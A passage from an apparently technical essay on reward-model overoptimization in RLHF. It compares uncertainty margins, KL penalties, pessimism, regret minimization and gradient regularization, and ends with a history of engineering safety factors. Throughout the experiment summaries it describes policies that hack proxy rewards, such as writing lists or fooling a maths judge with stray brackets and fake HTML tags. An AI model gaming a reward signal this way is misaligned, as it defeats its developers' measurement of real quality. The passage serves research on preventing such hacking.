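Q*(r) = p(r) · e^(−r/α) / C, where C = E_p[e^(−r/α)]

As before, the reward terms cancel, which leaves −α · ln C + α · KL(Q ‖ Q*). The total is therefore lowest at Q = Q*, where it equals −α · ln C.

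Hahami and colleagues set α equal to the policy's KL coefficient τ, which gives

reduced reward = −τ · ln E_p[e^(−r/τ)]

If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the expectation is e^(−μ/τ + σ²/(2τ²)), and the reduced reward becomes

μ − σ²/(2τ)

The adversary shifts the whole distribution down by σ²/τ, and the KL penalty adds half of that back to the reward. For the odd answer, with μ = 4 and σ = 2, an adversary with τ = 0.5 lowers the mean by 8 points and the penalty adds back 4, so the reduced reward is 4 − 8 + 4 = 0.

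The other rules correspond to different values of the penalty α. When α is very large, the adversary leaves the distribution almost unchanged, and the result is the ensemble mean. As α approaches zero, the adversary moves all the weight to the lowest reward in the distribution, which for an ensemble is the worst member's score. For values in between, a normal distribution gives the variance rule with λ = 1/(2α). The kσ rule results if the adversary has a fixed budget of B nats instead of a penalty. For a normal distribution, the lowest mean it can then reach is μ − σ√(2B), the same expression that limited the error under a KL budget, so k = 2 corresponds to 2 nats.

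The five scores for the odd answer are far from normal, and applying both formulas to them shows how much that matters:

| Price α | Exact formula | Normal formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.78 | 3.80 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | −16.00 |

When the penalty is low, the normal formula gives a value far below the worst ensemble member's score, which no distribution over these five scores could justify. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the formula as the default for small ensembles, because it is hard to infer the shape of the distribution from so few scores.

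Uncertainty can also raise the score or leave it unchanged. Hahami and colleagues give a Bayesian derivation that treats e^(r/τ) as the probability that an answer counts as optimal. The resulting score is μ + σ²/(2τ), which favours uncertain answers. A developer who wanted only the highest expected reward and fully trusted p would use the mean alone.

One reason to deduct a margin is the winner's curse, which makes the mean score too high for answers that stand out. Suppose true rewards vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the error in an unusual answer's score has a standard deviation of 2. By Gao and colleagues' formula for independent normal noise, a score of 4 then implies an expected true reward of only 0.8. Much of the margin therefore corrects this overestimate, and only the rest is caution.

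The two coefficients also need not be equal. τ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the reference policy, while α reflects how much the developer distrusts the estimated distribution. Hahami and colleagues set them equal for simplicity and suggest that α could be some other multiple of τ.

Tying the deduction to the KL penalty means that relaxing the penalty automatically increases the deduction. If an answer's score has mean μ and standard deviation σ, its odds relative to an answer whose score is certainly zero are multiplied by e^(μ/τ − σ²/(2τ²)). This factor never exceeds e^(μ²/(2σ²)), however small τ becomes. For the odd answer, the limit is e², or about 7. Without the deduction, its factor would be about 3,000 at τ = 0.5 and would keep growing as τ falls.

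The drawback of the tied rule is that it is sensitive to σ. With a KL coefficient of α = 0.01, which Coste and colleagues used in some of their reinforcement learning runs, it deducts 3.1 points from an answer with σ = 0.25 and 4.5 points from one with σ = 0.30. A slight misjudgement of σ could therefore outweigh a real difference in quality. The rule would also set λ to 50 at that coefficient, whereas Coste and colleagues found that best-of-n worked best with λ = 0.5, the value the rule gives when α = 1. Hahami and colleagues suspect that a freely tuned λ may partly compensate for badly calibrated variances.

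### Training on the reduced reward

During training, the policy generates an answer, the ensemble or last layer returns μ and σ, and the update uses the reduced reward. Zhai and colleagues add back the average deduction over all answers so far, so an answer with an average deduction keeps its full reward. This doesn't change the best policy, which depends only on the differences between rewards.

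They also point out that the KL penalty can be weak, or even negative, on a low-quality answer that the policy happens to sample. The penalty on a single sampled answer is τ · ln(π/π_ref). At the start of training, the policy and the reference policy are identical, so the penalty is zero for every answer, including an odd one with a wrongly high score. The penalty grows only as the policy becomes more likely to give that answer, while a margin applies in full the first time the answer appears.

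A new three-answer example shows how the two remedies interact. This time the bad answer is rare and has the highest score:

| Answer | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Good | 0.09 | 2 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Odd | 0.01 | 4 | −1 | 2 |

The reference policy earns an expected true reward of 0.17. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives the results below, with a deduction of 2σ in the last two rows. In the final row, the ensemble members wrongly agree about the odd answer, so the standard deviation for that answer is also 0.25.

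| Method | Ordinary | Good | Odd | True reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, τ = 1.25 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| KL penalty, τ = 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.84 | −0.56 | 3.7 |
| KL penalty and correct margin, τ = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.005 | 1.68 | 1.6 |
| KL penalty and mistaken margin, τ = 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.84 | −0.56 | 3.7 |

With the KL penalty alone, the best setting is near τ = 1.25. A lower τ lets the odd answer take over, and a higher one holds back the good answer. The penalty achieves at most 0.41, about a fifth of what the good answer is worth.

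The correct margin removes this compromise. It cuts the odd answer's score from 4 to 0, while the good answer drops only from 2 to 1.5. The policy can then move more than three times as far from the reference, measured in nats, and earn four times as much. Lowering τ further still helps, and at τ = 0.25 the true reward reaches 1.99. Distance alone doesn't explain the gain, because a policy that travels 1.6 nats under the KL penalty alone earns only about 0.2. **A correct margin permits more movement because it changes the direction of the movement.**

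The margin doesn't have to be exact. The odd answer's reduced score of 0 is still one point above its true reward, but it is low enough for the good answer to win. Deducting one standard deviation instead of two would still give a true reward of 1.33.

The margin does have to be large on the misjudged answer, though. In the last row the deductions are equal and cancel out, as they did when the ensemble shared a mistake about answer C, so the margin gives no protection against the error. Increasing k wouldn't help, because the deductions would still be equal. The main danger is that a developer who trusts the margin will lower τ from 1.25 to 0.5 and turn a modest gain into a loss.

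A margin can also be too large on a good answer. If the ensemble's scores for the good answer had a standard deviation of 1, the 2σ deduction would cancel that answer's whole advantage in the proxy reward. At τ = 0.5 the true reward would be 0.39, slightly less than the best the KL penalty achieves alone.

### Why pessimism can succeed where the plain estimate fails

Offline learning means choosing actions from a fixed dataset, with no chance to try them first. Optimizing against a finished reward model is similar, because no new judgements arrive to correct the model's mistakes. Researchers in offline learning call the use of lower bounds "pessimism", and a short argument shows its advantage.

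Let r̂(y) be the estimated reward of an answer, r(y) its true reward, and b(y) a margin at least as large as the error in the estimate. Let y* be the best answer and ŷ the answer with the highest r̂ − b. Then

r(ŷ) ≥ r̂(ŷ) − b(ŷ) ≥ r̂(y*) − b(y*) ≥ r(y*) − 2b(y*)

The first and last steps hold because b is at least as large as the error, and the middle step holds because ŷ has the highest lower bound. The loss is therefore at most 2b(y*), which depends only on how well the data cover the best answer. Choosing the answer with the highest plain estimate guarantees only that the loss is at most b(y*) plus the margin on the chosen answer, and that answer may have almost no data.

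More data does not always fix this. Suppose there are n comparisons, and all but one are between the same two answers. The remaining one compares the better of those two with a third answer that is truly one point worse than it. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the third answer wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it wins, the plain estimate ranks it first, because it has beaten the best answer and never lost. The average loss is therefore at least 0.27 points, whether n is a hundred or a million. A pessimistic estimate gives the third answer a wide margin and so does not rank it first.

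Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a result of this kind for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. In one problem with four possible answers, maximizing the plain estimate gives a reward at least 0.1 below the best possible on average, for any number of comparisons n above 1. Maximizing the pessimistic estimate gives a shortfall of at most a constant divided by √n, with high probability. Their general bound multiplies a statistical error, which shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, by a factor for how well the comparisons cover the features of the best policy's answers. This coverage condition places no requirement on how well other answers are covered.

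If the best answers are missing from the data, the bound becomes too loose to guarantee anything, and the pessimistic method picks an answer that the data covers better. The proof also assumes that judges choose according to the true reward and that the features can express it. The guarantee therefore accounts for errors from having too few comparisons, but not for a bias that all the judges share.

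Zhu and colleagues look for the single set of plausible weights that makes the policy as a whole look worst, instead of deducting a margin from each answer. Zhang and colleagues do much the same for language models. This is less pessimistic than using a separate margin for each answer. Suppose a policy gives two answers equally often, and two reward models are plausible, one scoring the answers 3 and 1 and the other scoring them 1 and 3. Taking the worst score for each answer values the policy at 1, a figure that requires both models to be right at once. Either model applied to both answers values the policy at 2. The whole-policy method is harder to use, because each answer's deduction depends on what else the policy does and changes throughout training.

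A method can also combine pessimism with a KL penalty. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) studies one that averages the observed rewards of each answer, subtracts a margin, and puts the result into the usual formula for the best KL-penalized policy. The margin is √(4 · ln(2SA/δ) / N), where S is the number of prompts, A the number of possible answers, N the number of times the answer appears with that prompt, and δ the accepted chance of failure. With one prompt, three answers, δ = 5% and rewards between 0 and 1, the margin is 0.44 for an answer with 100 observations and 0.04 for one with 10,000. The paper proves that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method has a better worst-case guarantee from the same amount of data and coverage.

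A strong enough KL penalty can make the margin unnecessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that estimates without a margin can suffice under a KL penalty, because any policy that could be optimal gives each answer at most a fixed multiple of its probability under the reference policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, that multiple is e^(1/τ), the limit given earlier, so an answer that is rare in the data stays fairly rare in the policy.

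However, the same factor appears in the guarantee. In Ji and colleagues' comparison, the bound on the loss without pessimism is proportional to e^(1/τ)/τ, whose exponential part is 2.7 at τ = 1 and about 22,000 at τ = 0.1. Developers therefore gain little from a margin if they keep τ high, but lowering τ to get more improvement out of the reward model removes the protection that made plain estimates safe.

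## Experiments that compare or combine the two

The theory predicts that a margin helps most when the KL penalty is weak, so a fair test compares the margin with a KL penalty at its best coefficient. An unpenalized run stopped at its best point is also a fair baseline, because in Gao and colleagues' experiments a KL penalty gained no more gold reward at a given divergence than early stopping did. Few experiments tune the penalty carefully, but several report enough to compare a margin with early stopping.

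### The first ensemble studies

Coste and colleagues ran the first broad test in 2023. They copied Gao's set-up, with a policy of 1.4 billion parameters, a gold reward model of 7 billion, and ensembles of smaller proxies. With best-of-n, taking the ensemble's lowest score or deducting the variance of its scores almost eliminated overoptimization, and gold reward rose by up to 70% compared with a single reward model. When they trained policies with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, the same rules without a KL penalty reduced overoptimization but didn't always remove it. Adding a small penalty, with τ = 0.01, removed it without lowering gold reward.

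This is the earliest evidence for combining a KL penalty with an uncertainty margin. The combination may help because even a light penalty keeps the policy away from gibberish, while the margin guards against fluent answers on which the ensemble disagrees. The margin in these runs was crude, though. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimated from five ensemble members has a relative error of about 71%, even if the scores are normally distributed.

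Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared reward model ensembles whose members differ only in the random seed for fine-tuning with ensembles whose members start from language models pretrained with different seeds. Both outperformed a single reward model, and separate pretraining worked better. Neither eliminated reward hacking, because all the members shared some errors. For instance, on requests for help, they overrated answers formatted as lists, and policies learned to write lists.

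Hahami and colleagues add that, in Eisenstein's experiments, the lowest-score rule could do worse than the plain mean when the ensemble was small or its members were alike. In a later experiment, Miao and colleagues trained policies from four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with three ensemble rules, and had GPT-4 compare each policy's answers with those of a common opponent. The lowest-score rule did best on Llama2-7B, but, consistent with those earlier results, the plain mean did best on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. On Llama3-8B the rules were close. Averaging several reward models is a fairly safe improvement, but whether deducting their disagreement adds anything depends on the models.

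### Penalizing unfamiliar answers in best-of-n

The "caution" method of Yu and colleagues subtracts from the reward the error of a small network trained to reproduce the reward model's internal features. They tested it with best-of-n on answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, scored by a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The true reward was whether the final answer was correct, so they needed no gold model. They trained the small network only on the language model's own answers to grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), then applied it to harder maths (MATH-500) and to mostly non-mathematical reasoning (BigBench-Hard).

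The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best number of samples and at 512 samples:

| Benchmark | Reward only: best / 512 | Reward and caution: best / 512 | Caution only: best / 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 / 71.5 | 82.6 / 81.1 | 81.3 / 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 13.6 / 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 / 1.7 | 18.5 / 11.0 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

There is no KL penalty here, but the number of samples limits the KL divergence. The best of 512 answers is at most 5.2 nats from the reference policy. The "best" column for the reward alone therefore shows what a well-chosen KL limit achieves, and caution adds 3.3 points to that result on GSM8K. The gap of almost 10 points at 512 samples mostly shows the effect of not setting a tighter limit.

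Surprisingly, choosing the most familiar answer without using the reward (last column) did nearly as well as the combination on GSM8K and better on the other two benchmarks. Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model's errors dominate its scores on problems much harder than those it was trained on. But this result also makes the experiment weak evidence for margins as estimates of reward error, because much of the benefit came from staying close to typical answers, which a KL penalty also does.

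The method was less accurate when the small network had to reproduce the features of a randomly initialized network instead of those of the reward model, and its accuracy at 512 samples never exceeded 74.9%. A more powerful predictor also made the method slightly worse, because it could reproduce the features of unusual answers too and therefore no longer flagged them.

In one example, the reward model scored 1,000 answers to a problem about laundry and ranked first a long, wrong one that ignored the required answer format. Caution moved it down to 996th. Yu and colleagues think the missing format probably caused the drop. A wrong answer in the right format would be harder to detect.

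The weight on caution also has to suit the reward model. When caution and the reward were scaled to the same spread, a weight of 0.8 on caution and 0.2 on the reward gave the best results on GSM8K. On BigBench-Hard, caution alone did better than the combination. A weight tuned on GSM8K would therefore have given the reward model too much influence on BigBench-Hard, just as a single τ can be too low for some tasks.

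Yu and colleagues don't include a rival method that regularizes the whole distribution in their main experiments, but they do discuss one, a chi-squared version of best-of-n by Huang, Block and colleagues (2025). It prevents the decline in performance at large n but seldom beats ordinary best-of-n at its best n. Yu and colleagues think this is because it treats all unusual answers alike.

### Distance in the reward model's latent space

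Miao and colleagues come closest to comparing the two remedies directly. They trained policies against the same reward model with either a KL penalty or an answer-specific penalty. The reward model, InfoRM, uses an information bottleneck, which compresses each answer into a short, noisy vector, and computes the score from that vector alone. Training favors vectors that predict judges' preferences and penalizes any other information they carry about the answer. This is meant to discard features such as length that happen to correlate with preference in the data.

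Answers that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking lay far from the reference policy's answers in this space, so the answer-specific penalty is proportional to that distance. In an ordinary reward model's internal space, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked answers.

Training used helpful and harmless prompts in equal numbers. GPT-4 then compared the two policies' answers, seeing each pair in both orders. The table shows how often the distance penalty won, tied and lost against the KL penalty, in percent:

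| Model | Helpful prompts: win / tie / lose | Harmless prompts: win / tie / lose |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 57.0 / 30.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 45.8 / 24.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.7 / 33.4 / 15.9 | 33.3 / 39.5 / 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.2 / 31.8 / 17.0 | 31.6 / 40.9 / 27.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 62.4 / 20.8 / 16.8 | 32.0 / 42.0 / 26.0 |

The distance penalty clearly outperformed the KL penalty on helpful prompts but only narrowly on harmless ones, where reward hacking was worse. So the KL penalty protected the policy almost as well on the prompts where it needed protection, and its disadvantage was that it restricted the policy unnecessarily on the helpful ones.

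The same trade-off was sharper with an ordinary reward model on Llama3-8B, where adding a KL penalty made the policy much better on harmless prompts and much worse on helpful ones. Against the policy trained without the KL penalty, the policy trained with InfoRM and the distance penalty won 42% of helpful comparisons and 73% of harmless ones. Against the policy trained with the KL penalty, it won 71% of helpful comparisons and 42% of harmless ones.

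The main results include only one KL-penalized policy for each pairing of model and reward model, so they don't show how much a lighter penalty would have narrowed the gap on helpful prompts. The benefit of the distance penalty also depends on how much reward hacking there is to prevent. With two helpful prompts for every harmless one, a mix that lowers the risk of hacking, InfoRM with the distance penalty won 26.3% of helpful comparisons and lost 24.0%.

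Miao and colleagues also propose using the share of answers whose distance from the reference answers is statistically extreme as a warning signal during training. This share rose sharply when hacking began, so developers could use it to decide when to stop training. It is less useful for judging the distance penalty, because a policy trained to keep this distance small will score well even if it has found errors elsewhere.

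### Regret instead of worst-case value

Wang and colleagues object to both remedies. They argue that a tighter KL limit only reduces how far the policy can follow the wrong objective, without correcting it. Pessimistic rewards do change the objective, but they guard against absolute loss even where every alternative would lose just as much. Wang and colleagues instead minimize worst-case regret, the largest gap in reward between the chosen policy and the best policy under any one plausible reward function.

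For example, suppose three answers have proxy rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and an adversary may change the rewards by 2 points in total. An adversary who wants to lower the policy's value takes both points from the policy's most likely answer, so the best defence is to give each of the top two answers half the time. An adversary who wants to cause regret adds both points to an answer that the policy gives too rarely. The best defence is then to give the top answer 75% of the time and the second 25%.

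If the proxy rewards are right, the regret policy earns 1.75 and the worst-case policy 1.5. Wang and colleagues prove that the regret policy never does worse when the true reward ranks the answers in the same order as the proxy. But if the top score is wrong and that answer is really worth −1, the regret policy earns −0.5 and the worst-case policy 0. Reward hacking usually involves errors like this, which change the ranking and so aren't covered by the theorem.

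In training, the method adds a bonus to sampled answers that score well but are improbable under the policy. This is almost the opposite of an uncertainty margin, and it requires no estimate of the error in individual answers.

Wang and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The proxy was a fine-tuned DeBERTa reward model that agreed with a larger gold model on 85.7% of comparisons. The table shows each method at the point where its gold reward peaked, with rewards measured as improvements over the initial policy and averaged over five seeds:

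| Method | Gold reward | Proxy reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, single proxy | 1.27 | 2.80 | 38.8 |
| PPO, single proxy | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27.2 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Ensemble mean minus variance | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36.2 |
| Information-bottleneck penalty | 0.87 | 2.90 | 44.7 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33.3 |
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32.5 |

The KL coefficient was zero in every run, so the experiment doesn't directly test the argument about tighter KL limits. But each row reports the result at its best stopping point, so GRPO's 1.27 is a reasonable estimate of what a well-tuned KL limit would achieve. Minimizing regret adds about 13% to that.

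The ensembles did worse than a single reward model, unlike in the earlier studies. This may be because their members were weaker, since they were five small encoders, such as DistilBERT and ELECTRA-small, rather than copies of the DeBERTa proxy. With the ensemble, deducting the variance raised gold reward only from 0.94 to 1.00. The information-bottleneck row isn't a fair test of Miao and colleagues' method either, because it kept the ordinary proxy reward and deducted a small information term taken from a separate model, with no penalty on distance from the reference answers.

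### Flat optima and moving references

Developers can also change how training searches for high rewards. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) describe a method that outperformed a KL penalty without estimating uncertainty for any answer. They argue that hacked answers often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change, such as one in formatting, changes the score a lot. If the true reward differs only slightly between similar answers, a sharp peak must be an error in the proxy.

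They turn this into a bound. Take pairs of similar answers whose proxy rewards differ by more than g, although their true rewards can differ by at most a smaller amount h. With s for the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry formula, these pairs raise the reward model's prediction loss by at least

2 · (s(g) − s(h))² × the share of such pairs among the policy's answers

If g = 3, h = 0.5 and one pair in ten is of this kind, the extra loss is at least 0.02. These pairs can't be measured directly during training, so the method subtracts a multiple of the squared gradient norm, which measures how steeply the expected reward changes with the model's parameters. To apply this penalty, it computes the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it, recomputes the gradient on the same answers, and uses the difference to move the parameters towards flatter regions. In one experiment, this lengthened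 each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

The first test used Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1-nano supplied the preferences for the reward model and also judged the results. The table gives the percentage of answers that it preferred to a reference answer:

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward optimization | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
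| No regularization | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

The KL penalty is better tuned here than in most such comparisons. Ackermann and colleagues tried five coefficients between 0.03 and 0.15 on the two smaller models, where gradient regularization scored 1.6 points higher, but only two on the largest model, where it scored 6.4 points higher. When they repeated the whole procedure for the 1.5B model with new seeds, gradient regularization again scored higher, by 3.2 and 1.7 points.

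The gains were larger when a language model marked maths answers. A 1.5B policy was trained on GSM8K against a judge of the same size that was given the correct answer. Without regularization, true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. In a similar run, a smaller policy learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The 1.5B policy reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularization. But Ackermann and colleagues took both coefficients from the earlier experiments without tuning them, so a better τ might have narrowed the gap.

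The same study also included reference resets, which keep the KL penalty but replace the reference policy with the current one at regular intervals, usually every 200 steps. The formula for the best KL-penalized policy suggests that resets should have no advantage over a smaller KL coefficient. Each round multiplies an answer's probability by e^(r/τ), so k rounds multiply it by e^(kr/τ), as a single round with coefficient τ/k would.

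In practice, resets raised a 1B Pythia model's win rate on summaries of Reddit posts from 62.2%, with the best of six fixed KL coefficients, to 78.1%. The win rate is how often the gold judge, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, scored the model's summary above the reference. Resets also helped a 2.8B Pythia model and a 0.5B Qwen model, but not a 1.5B Qwen model, which won about 82% of the time with or without them. Ackermann and colleagues also compared five rounds at τ = 0.3 with one long run at τ = 0.06. The proxy rewards were similar, as the formula predicts, but the gold reward was much higher with resets.

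The formula describes where training would end if it found the best policy exactly. Real training stops earlier, and policies with the same proxy reward can differ in true reward. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to flatness. Within each round, the gradient norm fell after the reward had levelled off, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's answers. Lowering τ on a matching schedule while keeping the reference fixed gave only part of the benefit.

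Flatness doesn't protect against every error. If a reward model steadily favours longer answers, for example, there is no sharp peak to avoid. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour flat, incorrect regions, although they didn't observe this. The theory also assumes that answers vary continuously, but text is discrete.

### Designs between the two remedies

With a single τ, the KL divergence differs between prompts. It grows with the square of the spread in a prompt's proxy rewards, so a prompt with twice the spread gets about four times the divergence, whether or not those rewards are reliable.

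Wang and colleagues' regret method addresses this by setting the adversary's budget for each prompt to a base amount plus a multiple of that prompt's current KL divergence. The method therefore allows for more error in the reward on prompts where the policy has moved further. They set the base amount by comparing the proxy with the gold model on a small set of answers from the initial policy. They don't penalize the divergence, so the policy can keep moving, but it has to hedge more as it does. The growing budget worked better than a fixed one.

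A separate penalty coefficient for each domain would be simpler, but none of these experiments includes one. Miao and colleagues' results on helpful and harmless prompts are a good reason to try it, since the same penalty helped one group and hurt the other. A developer would need true-reward measurements in each domain to choose the coefficients.

BSPO (Dai and colleagues, 2025), which Wang and colleagues also tested, replaces the gradual penalty with a threshold. A second model estimates which tokens are plausible given the reward model's training data. Tokens with a probability below one in 10,000 get a very low value, and the rest keep their ordinary reward, so the policy isn't penalized where there is data. BSPO reached a gold reward of 0.96, below plain GRPO, so the threshold either missed the important errors or blocked useful answers.

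Margins and KL penalties can also share a coefficient, as they do in Hahami and colleagues' tied rule. Under this rule the deduction shrinks as τ rises, so a test at high τ would show little benefit from a margin even if the margin were accurate. A proper comparison of the remedies would have to vary both τ and the size of the margin. Coste and colleagues' runs with and without a small penalty partly do this, but the recent studies mostly replace one remedy with the other.

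Hahami and colleagues also cite Xu and colleagues (2026), who send answers with uncertain scores to a stronger language model to judge. This takes more computation, but a good, unusual answer can keep its high score, whereas a margin would lower it.

### Gold models, small policies and short tasks

Most of these experiments measure true reward with another model, which can also be fooled, as Liu and colleagues' gold judge was. Wang and colleagues' gold model is a reward model trained on human preferences, and it may share the proxy's biases. GPT-4.1-nano both taught and judged the AlpacaFarm policies. The maths experiments avoid this problem because the answers are either right or wrong, but they provide little evidence about requests where quality is a matter of judgement.

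The policies are also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and most have 3 billion or fewer. A stronger policy can find errors that a weaker one would miss, so the best τ or margin for a small model may not suit a large one.

All the tasks consist of one prompt and one answer. On agent tasks with hundreds of steps, KL penalties on actions may be less reliable, as Laidlaw and colleagues' work on state occupancy suggests. Margins may also be less reliable, since an ensemble would have to score long records of actions that look ordinary individually.

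Finally, the comparisons measure the quality of the policy a margin produces, not whether the margin matched the reward model's errors. A deduction can improve the policy just by discouraging unusual answers, as caution did on BigBench-Hard. Testing calibration directly would require true rewards for answers from the optimized policy.

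## From one factor of safety to separate factors

Structural engineers also worked with an unchecked margin for more than a century. They used a single factor of safety without knowing how likely the resulting structures were to fail. Later they split it into several factors, mostly before they had the statistics to set the values.

### Allowable stress

Perel'muter's (2015) history of structural reliability requirements, *Развитие требований к безотказности сооружений*, traces the single factor of safety to the French engineer Navier, who proposed in the 1820s that the stress in a structure (the force per unit of area) be kept well below the stress that would break it. The Scottish engineer Rankine later defined the factor of safety as the ratio of a material's strength to the highest stress allowed in use, and considered 4 acceptable. He also pointed out that engineers can determine permanent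 loads accurately but not temporary ones. Almost a century passed before separate factors based on that observation appeared in building codes.

Early codes instead used allowable-stress design, in which the engineer checks that the total stress from all the loads stays below a fixed fraction of the material's strength. Bruce Ellingwood, who later helped to replace the method, gives an example in NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*. If the limit is 60% of the stress at which steel yields (starts to deform permanently), the implied factor of safety is 1/0.6, or 5/3. Code writers chose such numbers by judgement, and nobody knew the risk of failure.

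The factors generally fell as experience grew. For a common Soviet steel with a yield stress of 240 newtons per square millimetre, the stress limit under ordinary loads was 140 until 1942 and 160 afterwards, so the factor fell from 1.7 to 1.5. For rarer combinations of loads, such as those with hurricane winds, the factor fell from 1.4 to 1.33.

The "single" factor did vary between materials. American codes allowed steel beams up to 66% of their yield stress, but timber only 20 to 25% of the strength of small, flawless samples. These limits reflected engineers' sense of how variable each material was. But for a given material, the same limit applied to the total stress, whether it came from the building's own weight or from a storm.

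### Equal factors, unequal safety

In 1980 Ellingwood and three colleagues described two faults of the method in a report for the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST). First, equal factors give unequal safety. They compared two concrete roofs that must carry the same snow, a heavy one of beams and slabs and a light one made from a thin folded plate. Engineers can estimate a roof's own weight, its dead load, much more precisely than the snow, so with the same factor the heavy roof is less likely to fail.

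Suppose the design snow load is 30 units, the heavy roof weighs 90, and the light roof weighs 30. With a factor of 5/3, their strengths must be 200 and 100. After carrying its own weight, the heavy roof has 110 units left for snow, or 3.7 times the design load. The light roof has 70, or 2.3 times. Most of the heavy roof's extra margin comes from applying the factor to its own weight, which is known fairly accurately.

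If we instead multiply the weight by 1.2 and the snow by 1.6, and count on 90% of the strength, the required strengths fall to 173 and 93, and the roofs could carry 2.8 and 2.1 times the design snow. Some gap between these multiples should remain, because a 5% error in weight or strength is larger in absolute terms on a heavier roof.

### Loads that offset each other

The second fault is more dangerous. If one load counteracts another, allowable-stress design applies its factor to the small difference between them. In the report's example, a wall's own weight compresses its base by 400 pounds per square inch (psi), and wind puts one side under 500 psi of tension. The net tension is 100 psi and the tensile strength is 200 psi, so the design appears to have a safety factor of 2. But a 20% higher wind load raises the wind's tension to 600 psi and the net tension to 200 psi, the wall's full tensile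 strength. Wind force grows with the square of wind speed, so a 10% faster wind is enough to cause this.

On the opposite side, where the two loads add, the same increase raises the stress only from 50% to 56% of the compressive strength. The protection from a safety factor depends on how nearly the loads cancel. If the dead load offsets a fraction c of the wind stress, a factor of n on the difference covers wind loads only up to n − (n − 1)c times the design value. With n = 2, that limit is 1.2 times when c is 0.8, as here, and 1.05 times when c is 0.95.

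Separate factors reveal the problem. The 1980 report proposed multiplying the wind load by 1.3 and counting only 90% of a dead load that counteracts it. The net tension is then 650 − 360 = 290 psi, well above the strength, so the engineer has to change the design.

According to the report, engineers have attributed the failure of the Ferrybridge cooling towers to this fault. On 1 November 1965, three of the eight concrete towers at this Yorkshire power station collapsed in a gale that reached 80 miles per hour, according to the government's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1965). The towers were about 115 metres tall, with shells 13 centimetres thick. Their weight held the windward side down while the wind pulled it up.

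*Ferrybridge C Power Station*, in Grace's Guide, gives other causes. The designers had used wind speeds averaged over a minute, which left out shorter gusts, and the grouping of the towers increased the loads. These explanations are compatible, since the designers underestimated the wind and their method left little margin for that error. A separate wind factor would have left more margin, but it would not have corrected a wrong idea of how air flows between towers. Hansard (1966) reports that a year later engineers were examining every tower of 250 feet or more at some 31 power stations, and thought that towers at three other stations might need strengthening.

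### The first separate factors

The idea of separate factors predates the codes that adopted it. *Codes of practice related to harbour and coastal engineering in Denmark* (2000) mentions an early railway bridge by the engineer Gerber, and a Danish consultant who used partial factors for a power station in 1948. In 1926 Max Mayer proposed choosing design values by probability. In 1929 the Soviet engineer Khotsialov proposed designing for a stated probability of collapse, but the suggestion that engineers should plan for accidents met strong resistance.

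According to *Hungarian Experience in Structural Design Coding* (Szalai and Lenkei, 1992), Hungary was the first country to put partial factors into a national code, in December 1950. Only the year before, it had published concrete rules based on allowable stresses. The new rules followed Mayer's suggestion and divided a material's average strength by 1 + 3s, where s is the relative scatter of its strength. This reduced the average by about a quarter for a material with 10% scatter and by more than a third for one with 20%. The method is similar to subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from a reward.

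Goldenblat, Kostyukovsky and Popov proposed a system of partial factors in the Soviet Union in 1945. It became part of limit-state design, in which the engineer checks separately each condition that would make a structure unfit for use, such as collapse or excessive bending. A professor in Moscow wrote to the Communist Party's Central Committee to oppose the new code, and in 1952 the scientific senate of the city's construction university debated it. Opponents warned of confusion among engineers and economic damage. Gvozdev, who had developed the procedure, pointed to two Hungarian students in the room and said that their country had used it for two years without difficulty. Hungarian reformers had won approval by citing Soviet experience. The Soviet code took effect on 1 January 1955.

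In Denmark, Brinch Hansen developed partial factors for foundations and earthworks. Engineers multiply loads by these factors and divide soil strength by them. The table shows some of his values and those of two later codes, from a comparison reproduced in Vardanega and Bolton's *Design of Geostructural Systems* (2015).

| Quantity | Brinch Hansen, 1953 | Brinch Hansen, 1956 | Danish code, 1965 | Eurocode 7, 1993 |
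|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead load | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 (0.9 if helpful) |
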